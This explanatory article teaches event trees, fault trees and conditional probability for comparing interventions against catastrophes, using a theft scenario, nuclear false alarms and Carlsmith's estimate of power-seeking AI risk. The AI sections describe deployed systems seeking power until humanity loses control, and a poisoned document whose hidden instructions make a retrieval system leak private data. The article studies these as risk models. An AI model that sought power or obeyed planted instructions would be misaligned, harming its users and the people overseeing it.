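# Comparing interventions against catastrophe with event trees and conditional probabilities

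## What an event tree is and what it compares

An event tree is a diagram of what may follow from a single starting event. The starting event is on the left. The line splits, usually in two, at each later question that affects the outcome, and the possible outcomes are at the right-hand tips. Engineers draw event trees to work out how often a chain of failures will lead to disaster, and where something could break the chain. The method became prominent with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an assessment of American nuclear power plants. Analysts have since applied it to offshore drilling, terrorism, epidemics and artificial intelligence.

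The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a parachute jump to illustrate an event tree in its glossary of risk terms. The jump is the starting event. If the main parachute opens, the jumper floats to the ground. If it fails, the reserve either opens or fails too. Two yes-or-no questions could give four outcomes, but this tree has three because the reserve matters only if the main parachute fails.

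Analysts call the starting event the initiating event and give it a frequency, such as twice a year. Each fork represents a condition, and the branch probability is the probability that the condition is met, given that all the earlier conditions on that path were met. The outcome at each tip is called an end state.

A guide to drilling risk by the US offshore regulator, BSEE (2017), works through a slightly larger tree. An upset occurs 0.1 times per unit of time. System A should deal with it but fails with probability 0.02, in which case systems B and C must both work. B fails with probability 0.03, and if B works, C also fails with probability 0.03. If C fails, the crew can still soften the outcome, but fails to do so with probability 0.05. The path on which A fails, B works, C fails and the crew succeeds therefore has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.95, or about 0.000055. BSEE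 attaches a "given" to each of these figures, so the 0.03 for B is its failure probability given that the upset has occurred and A has failed. The frequencies at the tips of any tree should add up to the initiating frequency, which gives a useful check. The five tips here add up to 0.1.

Engineers usually define each fork in an event tree by whether a piece of equipment works or fails. When the danger is a person trying to do harm, each fork is whether that person succeeds at a step they must complete, and the arithmetic is the same.

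### Risk as a list of scenarios

An event tree is one way to apply a definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* and that the field still uses. They reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x) of the scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. In an event tree, each path from start to tip is a scenario s, multiplying the probabilities along the path gives p, and the end state determines x.

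They objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and preferred "probability and consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and the certainty of one death have the same product, but hardly anyone regards them as the same risk. The product is still useful. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* treats it as expected damage, for instance in euros per year. But an analyst who reports only the product leaves out whether the danger is a likely small loss or an unlikely large one.

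Many of the probabilities in a tree are for events that have never happened. Kaplan and Garrick defined a probability as a degree of confidence, and distinguished it from a frequency, which is what someone would count over many repetitions, real or imagined. They used frequencies to calibrate confidence. For example, if a basket holds 1,000 well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person has in drawing number 632 or lower. The same person can use that scale for a horse race or a reactor. Kaplan and Garrick answered the objection that there are too few data to use probabilities by saying that when data are scarce, there is nothing else to use. They also held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same number. This is more an ideal than a description, since real assessors seldom share all their evidence.

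Their fuller definition replaces the single value for each scenario's frequency with a probability curve, so the analyst can say "probably between one in 300 and one in 3,000 a year". Single values are enough for learning how the method works.

### The risk of one route

In an invented example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a facility stores a hazardous material that someone might steal and release. Once an attempt begins, a catastrophe requires four conditions: the thief gains access, makes the material usable, stays undetected until using it, and causes a release that grows into a catastrophe. Outsiders try to break in about twice a year (Route A), and an employee who already has access makes an attempt about once in fifty years (Route B).

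| Condition | Route A: branch probability | Route A: attempts still going, per year | Route B: branch probability | Route B: attempts still going, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt begins | – | 2 | – | 0.02 |
| Access gained | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Material made usable | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| Undetected until use | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Release becomes catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |

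The licence to multiply down a column comes from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of B given A is the share of A cases that are also B cases:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), and so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Add a further condition C and apply the same step again, treating "A and B" as a single event:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of conditions. Multiply the result by the number of attempts a year, f, and the frequency of the whole route is

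f × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄,

where each p is a branch probability. For Route A that gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.001 catastrophes a year.

Counting attempts gives the same result. At two attempts a year, outsiders make 10,000 attempts in 5,000 years, and 1,000 of them get in. Of those, 200 make the material usable, 100 of the 200 go undetected and lead to releases, and five of the releases become catastrophes. Five catastrophes in 5,000 years is a rate of 0.001 a year.

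The chain rule is exact even when the steps affect one another, provided that each probability is conditional on the steps before it. People often mistakenly think it requires the steps to be independent. The 0.2 for making the material usable has to describe thieves who have already got past the locks, who are probably more capable than the average person who tries. An analyst who uses the figure for the average would-be thief has assumed independence without noticing. If the same skill or failure helps at several steps, which is called dependence, the answer can then be badly wrong.

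### Adding the routes

Route B comes to 0.02 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0004 a year. Strictly, the two routes belong to separate event trees because they have different initiating events. Their catastrophic tips add up to 0.0014 a year.

Adding the probabilities gives the right total only if no catastrophe is counted twice. For any two events, the probability that at least one happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and the last term is zero when A and B cannot both happen. Two lines in the same tree can never both happen, because they split at a fork with opposite answers, but lines in different trees can overlap unless the analyst defines the trees to prevent it. Here, an outsider who bribes an employee for the key could fall under either route, so the analyst needs a rule such as "any attempt with inside help belongs to Route B". Kaplan and Garrick likewise asked that scenario categories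 not overlap.

They also proposed a further category, "other", for scenarios that nobody has thought of. They pointed out that there is always one piece of evidence about this category, which is that none of its scenarios has happened yet. This evidence is often weak. Fifty years without an unforeseen catastrophe make a frequency above about 0.06 a year implausible, because at that rate the chance of going fifty years without one is 5%. But that limit is still more than forty times the total frequency for the two routes on the list.

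Outsiders account for 99% of the attempts in the example but 71% of the risk. Insider attempts are rare, but each is forty times as likely to end in catastrophe (one in 50, compared with one in 2,000 for outsiders). A record of attempted thefts would not show this difference. Comparing the two totals also assumes that catastrophes from both routes are about equally bad. If insiders could take ten times as much material, the comparison would have to include the amount of damage.

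### Reading a small frequency as a probability

The NRC warns against using "frequency" and "probability" interchangeably. A frequency is measured in events per year and can exceed one, which a probability cannot. For example, outsiders' attempts have a frequency of two per year.

For rare events, frequency and probability are nearly equal. If catastrophes come at random at a steady average rate of f a year, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−ft), where e is about 2.718. When ft is small, this is very nearly ft, because the first correction is only (ft)²/2. With f = 0.0014, the exact probability is 0.001399 for one year and 1.39% for ten years, so "about 1.4% in a decade" is a fair statement. Over a century, ft is 14% and the exact probability is 13.1%. Over a thousand years, ft is 1.4, which is too large to be a probability, and the exact probability is 75%.

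The approximation can overstate the yearly probability of a catastrophe but never understate it. A year with two catastrophes counts twice toward the frequency, which is the expected number, but only once toward the probability of at least one. This holds even if the events come in clusters. The formula does not work for a changing rate, so if attempts double over the decade, the analyst has to add up the years one at a time.

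### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree runs forward in time from a starting event, while a fault tree runs backward from a failure. The analyst writes the failure at the top and its possible causes below, joined by gates. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. The NRC's fault tree for its parachute example lists a tangled chute and a chute that never deployed under "reserve chute fails," with ordinary causes such as a broken rip cord and a dead battery lower down.

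The 0.1 for outsiders gaining access could come from such a tree. Suppose a thief must get inside the fence AND open the vault. Getting inside takes a forged badge (probability 0.2) OR a gap in the patrols (0.375). If those two are independent, the thief fails at both with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and so gets inside the other half of the time. If a thief who gets inside opens the vault one time in five, access has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The tree also gives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events sufficient for the top event. Here there are two, a forged badge with opening the vault and a gap in the patrols with opening the vault, so every route to access includes opening the vault.

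BSEE recommends using an event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree beneath each fork whose probability needs explaining. A fault tree suits a question such as "how could this lock fail?", where order in time hardly matters. Event trees are especially useful when several barriers stand one behind another, as the University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Event trees* also advises. A bow-tie diagram combines the two, with a fault tree on the left, the critical event in the middle, and an event tree on the right.

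A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows, rather than events arranged along a single line of time. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Suppose inspectors count the stock between the theft and the use of the material in half of all cases, and a thief escapes notice with probability 0.3 if they do and 0.7 if they don't. The event tree contains only the average, 0.5. The network keeps both probabilities, and it can also be used to reason backward. If a thief went undetected, the probability that there was no count is 0.35 / 0.5, or 70%.

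This makes networks the better choice when one factor affects many steps, or when new evidence keeps coming in. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest using a network for AI-enabled cyber attacks, where the risk depends jointly on what the AI model can do, what resources the attacker has and how vulnerable the target is. They also note that large networks are laborious to build and compute, and that the pattern of arrows is itself a strong assumption that is hard to validate. The tables grow quickly too, since a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight rows and one with ten needs 1,024. Event trees can also grow quickly, because ten forks can mean 1,024 tips, although pruning usually removes most of them. For a handful of steps in a known order, a tree is easier to draw and much easier for an outsider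 to check.

### What the tree compares

The 0.0014 a year is the baseline, the risk before anyone does anything new. An intervention is anything that lowers an initiating frequency, a branch probability or the harm at the end. A safeguard here is a technical measure built into a system to block or interrupt a step, such as storing the material in a form that is hard to process. An access control, such as vetting or key-card rules, limits who can obtain a capability, a material or a piece of information. An institutional check is a review, inspection or decision, such as a stock count, by which people or organisations can stop a pathway. Kaplan and Garrick used "safeguards" more loosely, for anything that stands between a hazard and the damage, even knowing about the hole in the road. They added that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

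They also argued that a risk can be judged acceptable or unacceptable only alongside the costs and benefits of the other options. Making that comparison is the main reason for drawing the tree. A facility manager learns rather little from the total of 0.0014 a year alone, and more from recalculating it with one number changed. Suppose better locks halve the outsiders' chance of access, from 0.1 to 0.05. Route A falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, Route B stays at 0.0004, and the total drops to 0.0009 a year. The total risk falls by 36% rather than half because the locks don't affect Route B, where the insider already has a key.

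## Drawing the pathway as a series of conditions

The 36% reduction from better locks is right only if the analyst has drawn all the facility's routes. Estimating probabilities more carefully can't make up for a missing route, because nobody estimates the probability of a route that isn't on the diagram.

### The procedure

The analyst starts by defining the end state. "A release that kills more than a thousand people" is much better than "catastrophe", which is too loose for two people to count in the same way. The analyst also picks a unit of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses US dollars of economic damage for its models of AI-assisted cyber attacks. The end state needs a time window too. For attempts that recur, this can be a year or a decade, with a given frequency of attempts. For a one-off development, such as a new technology,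 the date goes into the conditions ("by 2050"), and a later date raises the total probability.

The next step is to choose an initiating event that people can count and that happens before the interventions under comparison take effect. If the facility's tree began with "a thief reaches the vault", the starting frequency would already include the effects of the fence and the patrols. Murray and colleagues split this frequency into the number of actors who might attack and the number of attempts each makes in a year, because an AI tool could draw in more attackers or let each one attack more often. For example, the facility's two attempts a year might come from four groups that each try once every two years.

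Some dangers have no clear initiating event. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, names a hazard, an event and a consequence for each of six risks. This is easy for weapons, where the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. But Chin finds no single event for environmental harm from data centres, because the damage builds up continuously, and the trigger for a war that grows out of an AI race could be almost anything. Event trees suit such cases poorly, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse risks such as labour market disruption.

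The analyst then lists the conditions between the initiating event and the end state in causal order. The chain rule gives the same product in any order, but this one makes the probabilities easier to judge. For example, it is easier to estimate how often a thief who has the material could process it than how often a thief who could process it would have got in.

The analyst then checks whether each condition is necessary by asking whether the catastrophe could still happen if it failed. An accomplice would help a thief, but some thieves manage alone, so making an accomplice a condition with probability 0.3 would remove every lone thief from the total. Gaining access to the building is necessary on Route A, but a thief could instead hijack a delivery truck, so the hijacking gets its own route. Asking this question about every condition is an easy way to find routes that skip one.

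### Forward from the hazard, backward from the harm

An analyst can look for conditions by working forward from an AI system's capabilities or backward from a harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing both. In one of its forward chains, an AI system with advanced reasoning exploits a software vulnerability, which disrupts critical infrastructure and harms society. One of its backward chains starts with the mass manipulation of a society. That requires advanced modelling of human psychology, which in turn requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour.

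Working forward requires a list of hazards to start from. Wisakanto and colleagues draw theirs up by going through an AI system's characteristics, which they call aspects: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, and its affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings it can act through. They add the areas of life where harm could occur, and then apply three exercises:

- Bottleneck analysis takes one aspect at a time, sets it to the highest level plausible for that system, holds the others fixed, and looks for harms that become possible.
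- Competence–incompetence analysis separates harm from a system that succeeds at something people don't want from harm caused by a system that fails at something they do want.
- Interaction analysis looks at combinations. Logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network might together allow attack planning that no two of them would.

They then trace each hazard to a harm. In one example, an AI system can add outside documents to its reference library, and an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The system takes in the document, later retrieves it while answering a routine query, and forwards private data to a stranger. Each of these events can become a condition in a tree.

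Murray and colleagues object that the forward search leaves a potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios. Their own method also starts with many, since combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 combinations in their cyber example. They narrow these down by plausibility (hobbyist hackers rarely attack well-guarded defence targets) and by what has happened before, then favour the scenarios in which AI would help attackers most. Because filtering by history tends to remove whatever is new, they keep a few novel elements.

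Within each chosen scenario, Murray and colleagues mostly work backward from the harmful event, breaking it down into what it requires, much as in a fault tree. This is a good way to find necessary conditions, because the list includes only what the harm requires. But it finds only the causes of harms somebody has already named, so it makes sense to draw each route backward and to search forward for routes nobody has drawn. Wisakanto and colleagues also work backward to check whether a forward analysis is complete.

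Chin's flowcharts are useful first drafts for this work. The biological one runs from a design tool through the design, production and release of an agent to the resulting harm, and it shows where upstream and downstream measures could go. Chin notes that each chart covers only one scenario and includes no probabilities.

### How finely to split

"Access gained" could be one condition or five: finding the building, passing the fence, avoiding the patrols, reaching the vault and opening it. Murray and colleagues give reasons for both choices. Small steps are more self-contained and easier to estimate. They show which part of the route contributes most to the risk, and they can match narrow tests of what an AI model can do. But a longer list costs more money to estimate, and it is more likely to leave out some way of succeeding that an expert would have allowed for when judging access as a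 whole. Experts may also picture different attacks. If one imagines a night-time burglar and another a daytime impostor, the first expert's figure for the fence and the second's for the vault may not combine to describe any single attack.

Their rules for striking the balance come to this:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model has captured every way in which AI could affect it.
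- Leave out steps whose different outcomes would send the attack down different paths.
- Leave out steps that would help the attacker but aren't necessary.
- Leave out a step if an earlier one already covers the ways it could fail.
- Don't split a step if choosing the parts would add more error than asking about the whole. This usually happens when there are data on how often the whole step succeeds but not on how.

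If the facility had good records of how many intruders reached the material, the last rule would be a reason to keep access as a single condition. The rule against diverging paths keeps each model to a single line, which makes the probabilities easy to multiply, but any alternative path needs a separate model. Coverage then depends almost entirely on which scenarios the analyst chose at the beginning.

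### Carlsmith's six conditions

One much-discussed tree of this kind concerns the possibility that AI systems will take power from humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe of this sort by 2070. By existential catastrophe he meant, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. They appear in the table as "advanced planning systems".

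| Condition, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier conditions | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced planning systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
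| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The pathway can be drawn as a tree with a single line and six forks. The "no" branch at each fork leads to an end state without this kind of catastrophe, so only one of the seven end states includes it. The tree doesn't start with a yearly frequency, so the product of the conditional probabilities along the line is the probability of this catastrophe over the whole period to 2070.

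Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Modest changes to the six probabilities are enough to double their product. For example, raising each of the four middle figures by about a fifth, to 95%, 48%, 77% and 48%, would bring the total to 10.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the conditions, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, kept the first and last figures but changed the middle four to 90%, 75%, 90% and 80%. Each of these is at most twice Carlsmith's figure, but Lifland's total is 30%, nearly six times as high.

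People can divide the same pathway into different conditions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate conditions, while Carlsmith's third condition covers both. The review also includes the condition that some systems are situationally aware, meaning they know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. People who divide a pathway differently can compare their overall probabilities if they agree on the end state, but they can't compare their probabilities condition by condition.

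Carlsmith also restated his argument with three conditions: the systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The middle figure fell from 40% to 35% because it is no longer conditional on strong incentives. The product is 4.6%. It should be no lower than the six-condition total, since dropping the requirement for incentives can only add cases. The gap of half a percentage point is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, and Carlsmith rounded both totals to 5%, but redrawing a tree with fewer conditions is a quick way to check whether someone's numbers are consistent.

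### The missing routes

Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound because the catastrophe could happen without all six conditions. Each of his examples skips a condition. Researchers might build advanced planning systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Someone might unintentionally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Systems too limited to meet his definition might still seek power. He added perhaps one or two percentage points for all such routes, and described the adjustment as "especially unprincipled".

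He left out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI giving dangerous powers to the wrong people. Lifland's review gives some idea of how much a wider scope might add, since Lifland put the six conditions together at 30% and any existential catastrophe involving AI at roughly 35–40%. Both authors therefore thought the missing routes mattered less than the main one. On their figures, the disagreement about the middle four conditions is far larger than anything the missing routes add. But neither had drawn those routes in the same detail, so these additions are much rougher than the totals they adjust.

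Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure "much too low". Soares and Lifland also both worried that a list of things that must go wrong makes safety look like the default. Lifland preferred to start from the states in which humanity would be permanently safe and ask how likely it is to reach one. In particular, Lifland thought readers of the six conditions would imagine one AI system, or a few, and forget how many developers there might be. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Carlsmith's fourth condition covers all the developers, since it says "some deployed systems", but people may answer as if it covered only one.

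Carlsmith replied that a focus on reaching a good future was too broad, because it would include the misuse of well-behaved AI, mediocre futures without any catastrophe, and disasters that have nothing to do with AI. But he accepted that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland conceded that the broader project would be harder, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

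The two framings are logically equivalent. If catastrophe needs all six conditions, then the failure of any one of them prevents it, and Carlsmith's positive version of the argument gives about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. People may still give inconsistent estimates for the two versions. A related criticism, also about estimation, is that long lists of conditions produce low totals whatever the subject (the "multiple-stage fallacy"). Carlsmith defended his list by arguing that a short argument can hide conditions that a long one makes visible. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the report, he said that giving up on breaking claims into parts was not a solution.

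### All the conditions or any of the routes

Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning that the disaster happens only if all the conditions hold, whereas in a disjunctive model any one of several conditions is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Carlsmith's report as an example of a conjunctive model and a 2022 post by Soares on AI ruin as an example of a disjunctive one.

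In a conjunctive model, the disaster can't be more likely than its least likely condition. Even if four of Carlsmith's conditions were certain, the two at 40% would hold the total probability to 16%. In a disjunctive model, the total is at least as high as the probability of the most likely route, and at most the sum of the probabilities of all the routes. Making any one condition impossible removes a conjunctive risk, so the analyst can look for the cheapest one to block, but removing a disjunctive risk requires blocking every route.

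Purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models are both simplifications, as the forum entry also notes, and most real disasters mix the two. The facility's risk is disjunctive between its two routes and conjunctive along each. "Passing the fence" is also disjunctive, because either a forged badge or a gap in the patrols is enough. Anyone who draws a tree with a single route is therefore claiming that every alternative is either negligible or included in one of the conditions, and a critic can check that claim one condition at a time.

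### How drawing errors distort the total

Suppose thieves try to hijack one of the delivery trucks every five years, succeed half the time, and then face the same odds as a thief on Route A. This route has a frequency of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0005 catastrophes a year, which raises the total from 0.0014 to 0.0019. Leaving it out understates the risk and overstates the share of it that the locks prevent. They still prevent 0.0005 catastrophes a year, but that is 26% of the corrected total instead of 36%.

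A vague condition can make the total too high or too low. "Material made usable" might mean usable at all, or usable enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 20% of thieves with access make the material usable in some form, but only half of those reach the higher grade. Releases of higher-grade material cause a catastrophe 10% of the time, other releases never do, and the grade doesn't affect detection. The probabilities for the usability and catastrophe branches are then 0.2 and 0.05 under the broad meaning, and 0.1 and 0.1 under the narrow one. Both pairs multiply to 0.01. But if one expert estimates the first branch using the broad meaning and another estimates the second using the narrow one, the product is 0.02 and Route A's probability doubles, while the opposite mix halves it.

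Carlsmith admitted that his conditions were too imprecise for a prediction market, and terms such as "strong incentives" and "much harder" are indeed vague. The $1 trillion threshold is more exact, and he compared it to about six Hurricane Katrinas to illustrate its size. He also warned that a very precise condition can exclude scenarios that ought to count.

Double-counting a condition makes the total too low. For example, an analyst might add "gets past the patrols" after "access gained" and give it a probability of 0.5. But the 0.1 for access already accounts for the patrols, and a thief who has reached the material has got past them on the way in, so the right probability is 1. The extra 0.5 cuts Route A to 0.0005 and the total for the original two routes to 0.0009 a year, the same figure as with the better locks, even though nothing at the facility has changed.

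## Finding the transitions an intervention can change

After drawing the routes, the analyst marks every number in the tree that each proposed intervention would change. Vetting new staff would make insider attempts rarer, so it would lower Route B's initiating frequency of 0.02 a year. Better locks would change a branch probability. Keeping less material at the facility would reduce the final harm. If the end state is "more than a thousand deaths", part of that benefit appears as a lower probability at the last fork, because fewer releases would cross the threshold. The releases that still cross it would also kill fewer people, but the tree doesn't show this unless the analyst records the size of the harm.

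An intervention can also add a branch. On Route B, "access gained" has a probability of 1 because the employee has a key. If the vault required two employees' key cards, a lone insider could fail, and the tree would need a "no" branch at that point. Other interventions act at several points in the tree. Guards may stop thieves on the way in and catch them on the way out, and an analyst who marks only the first effect will undervalue them.

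The table places one intervention of each kind on the facility's three routes, with the hijacked delivery trucks as Route C.

| Intervention | Condition it acts on | Route A: outsiders | Route B: employee | Route C: hijackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard: store the material in a form that is hard to process | Material made usable | Less likely | Less likely, though an employee may know the process | Less likely, if the trucks carry the same form |
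| Access control: two key cards to open the vault | Access gained | Less likely | No longer certain | No effect |
| Institutional check: count the stock every day | Undetected until use | Less likely | Less likely, unless the employee does the counting | No effect, because a missing truck is obvious anyway |

The cells with no effect limit how much a measure can reduce the risk. Route C contributes 0.0005 of the 0.0019 catastrophes a year, so even perfect key cards or perfect counts would leave 26% of the risk. They would leave more if thieves who can't open the vault target the trucks instead.

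An analyst can choose the right fork and still give it the wrong probability. In the earlier example, a thief escaped notice with probability 0.3 when inspectors counted the stock and 0.5 on average. Counting every time might not lower the average to 0.3 if inspectors now count mainly after an alarm. Thieves who set off alarms are probably clumsier than the rest and easier to catch with or without a count. The 0.3 would then apply to clumsy thieves, while the extra counts would mostly involve careful ones.

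### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished what people can learn by watching a system from what they can learn by changing it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) calls these seeing and doing. Seeing gives P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x happens. Doing gives P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone makes x happen. A branch probability taken from past records is a P(y | x), but forecasting what an intervention will achieve requires P(y | do(x)).

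The two can lead to opposite conclusions. Imagine 1,000 storage sites, of which 200 are high-risk, perhaps because they hold more valuable material. Inspectors know which sites are high-risk and mostly visit those. At any site, an inspection halves the chance of a theft during the year.

| Type of site | Inspected sites | Thefts there | Sites not inspected | Thefts there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 150 | 15 (10%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
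| Low-risk | 100 | 1 (1%) | 700 | 14 (2%) |
| All | 250 | 16 (6.4%) | 750 | 24 (3.2%) |

Inspections halve the theft rate. If inspectors visited every site, there would be 20 thefts at high-risk sites and 8 at low-risk ones, so P(theft | do(inspected)) is 2.8%. If they visited none, there would be 40 and 16, a rate of 5.6%. Someone who sees only the bottom row may conclude that inspections are useless or worse, because P(theft | inspected) is 6.4%, twice the rate at the other sites.

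A tree makes it clear where the difference comes from. Let the first fork be the type of site, the second whether inspectors visit, and the third whether a theft follows. Genewein, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees*, gave procedures for both operations on trees like this. To see an inspection, the analyst deletes the paths without one and rescales what is left. This changes the first fork too, because 150 of the 250 inspected sites are high-risk, so the probability of a high-risk site rises from 0.2 to 0.6. To do an inspection, the analyst sets the "inspected" branch to 1 wherever it occurs and leaves the earlier fork at 0.2. The results are

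P(theft | inspected) = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064

P(theft | do(inspected)) = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028.

Sending inspectors to a site doesn't make its contents more valuable, so the probabilities at the first fork shouldn't change. *Active learning of causal probability trees* (2022) similarly defines an intervention as producing a new tree that differs from the old one only at the forks that decide the variable in question. Real interventions rarely change a branch's probability to 0 or 1. Better locks, for example, only halve the outsiders' chance of access, but the analyst still changes only the probabilities at that fork.

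This works only if the tree includes the forks that matter. Without the column for type of site, the same record would also fit a very different explanation, in which all sites are alike and each inspection doubles the risk by revealing the layout to thieves. Inspecting every site would then raise the overall rate from 4% to 6.4%, rather than lower it to 2.8% as in the first explanation. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that observational data alone, however plentiful, almost always leave questions about the effects of interventions unanswered. The analyst also needs some knowledge of the causes, such as how inspectors choose sites, or a trial that assigns inspections at random.

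A missing fork can also make the probabilities further along the route wrong after an intervention. Suppose a fifth of the outsiders who attack the facility are skilled. They get in 30% of the time and, once in, make the material usable 30% of the time. For everyone else, both figures are 5%. Overall, this gives the same branch probabilities as before, 0.1 for access and 0.2 for making the material usable. The facility then installs locks that keep out all the unskilled thieves and reduce the skilled thieves' access to 25%. Access falls to 0.05, as before, but every thief who gets in is now skilled, so the next branch rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If the later steps are equally hard for both groups, Route A falls to 0.00075 catastrophes a year. The simpler tree gave 0.0005 because it kept the 0.2, which was correct for the mix of thieves who got past the old locks.

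### A model of nuclear war by mistake

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) applied this kind of mapping to an event that has never happened. In an inadvertent nuclear war, one country wrongly concludes that it is under nuclear attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They drew the routes to such a war between the United States and Russia as a fault tree, but the steps after an alarm can also be read forward as an event tree.

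In the American system, when one set of sensors gives a first sign of attack, operators hold a missile display conference to investigate the signal. If a second type of sensor confirms it, they hold a threat assessment conference. A high-confidence assessment leads to a missile attack conference, where the president must decide whether to launch before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated response. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian procedures were roughly equivalent. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held from 43 to 255 missile display conferences each year, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. It is not known to have ever held a missile attack conference. The closest Russian equivalent was in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a possible submarine-launched missile and Russian leaders decided not to respond.

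Barrett and colleagues assumed that in calm times, leaders would face a launch decision only if both satellites and radar showed evidence of an attack. In a crisis, evidence from one type of sensor could be enough, and even a first-stage alarm that operators had not explained in time could count as an attack. They also included nuclear terrorism that resembles an attack by the other country. In their base case, it produced alarms serious enough for a launch decision at a median rate of 0.0006 a year, compared with 0.01 a year for ordinary false alarms.

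Their mean estimate of the annual probability was 0.02, and their median was 0.009. The 90% range ran from 0.0002 to 0.07, a 350-fold difference. The range was wide because the inputs were uncertain. Barrett and colleagues had no historical case for estimating the probability that leaders would launch in a crisis when faced with a serious false alarm, so they gave every value from 0 to 1 equal weight. For calm times, they had only the 1995 case. They advised readers to put more weight on ranges and trends than on particular values.

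Crises nevertheless account for about half of the mean estimated risk. The authors took one crisis in fifty years as most likely, with an upper limit of three, and assumed that a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days, which implies an average of only a little more than half a day of crisis per year. At the average alarm rate from 1977 to 1983, the two countries would have about 17 first-stage alarms between them during a typical crisis, and somebody would have to explain each one before time ran out.

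That race against time is a transition that an intervention can change. If explaining an alarm takes y minutes on average and leaders have w minutes, the model gives the probability that the alarm is still unexplained as

P(unexplained) = e^(−w/y).

Barrett and colleagues took 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y. For an apparent attack on Russia by land-based missiles during a crisis, their most likely value of w was 16 minutes, which leaves about 1% of alarms unexplained. For missiles from a submarine close to the coast, w was effectively zero, so nearly all alarms remain unexplained. Keeping submarines far from the other country's coast would therefore lower this branch probability without changing the number of alarms, provided the other country believes the submarines are far away.

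The second measure, proposed by the nuclear-forces analyst Pavel Podvig, was to lower the alert level for part of the time. Barrett and colleagues assumed that a country on lower alert would not launch in response to a false alarm, so this measure acts on the launch decision. They modeled both measures in the base case, and again assuming that leaders would never launch in calm times.

| Measure | Median yearly probability, base case | Median yearly probability, launch possible only in a crisis |
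|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country keeps its submarines far away | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both do | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both do | 0.005 | 0.001 |

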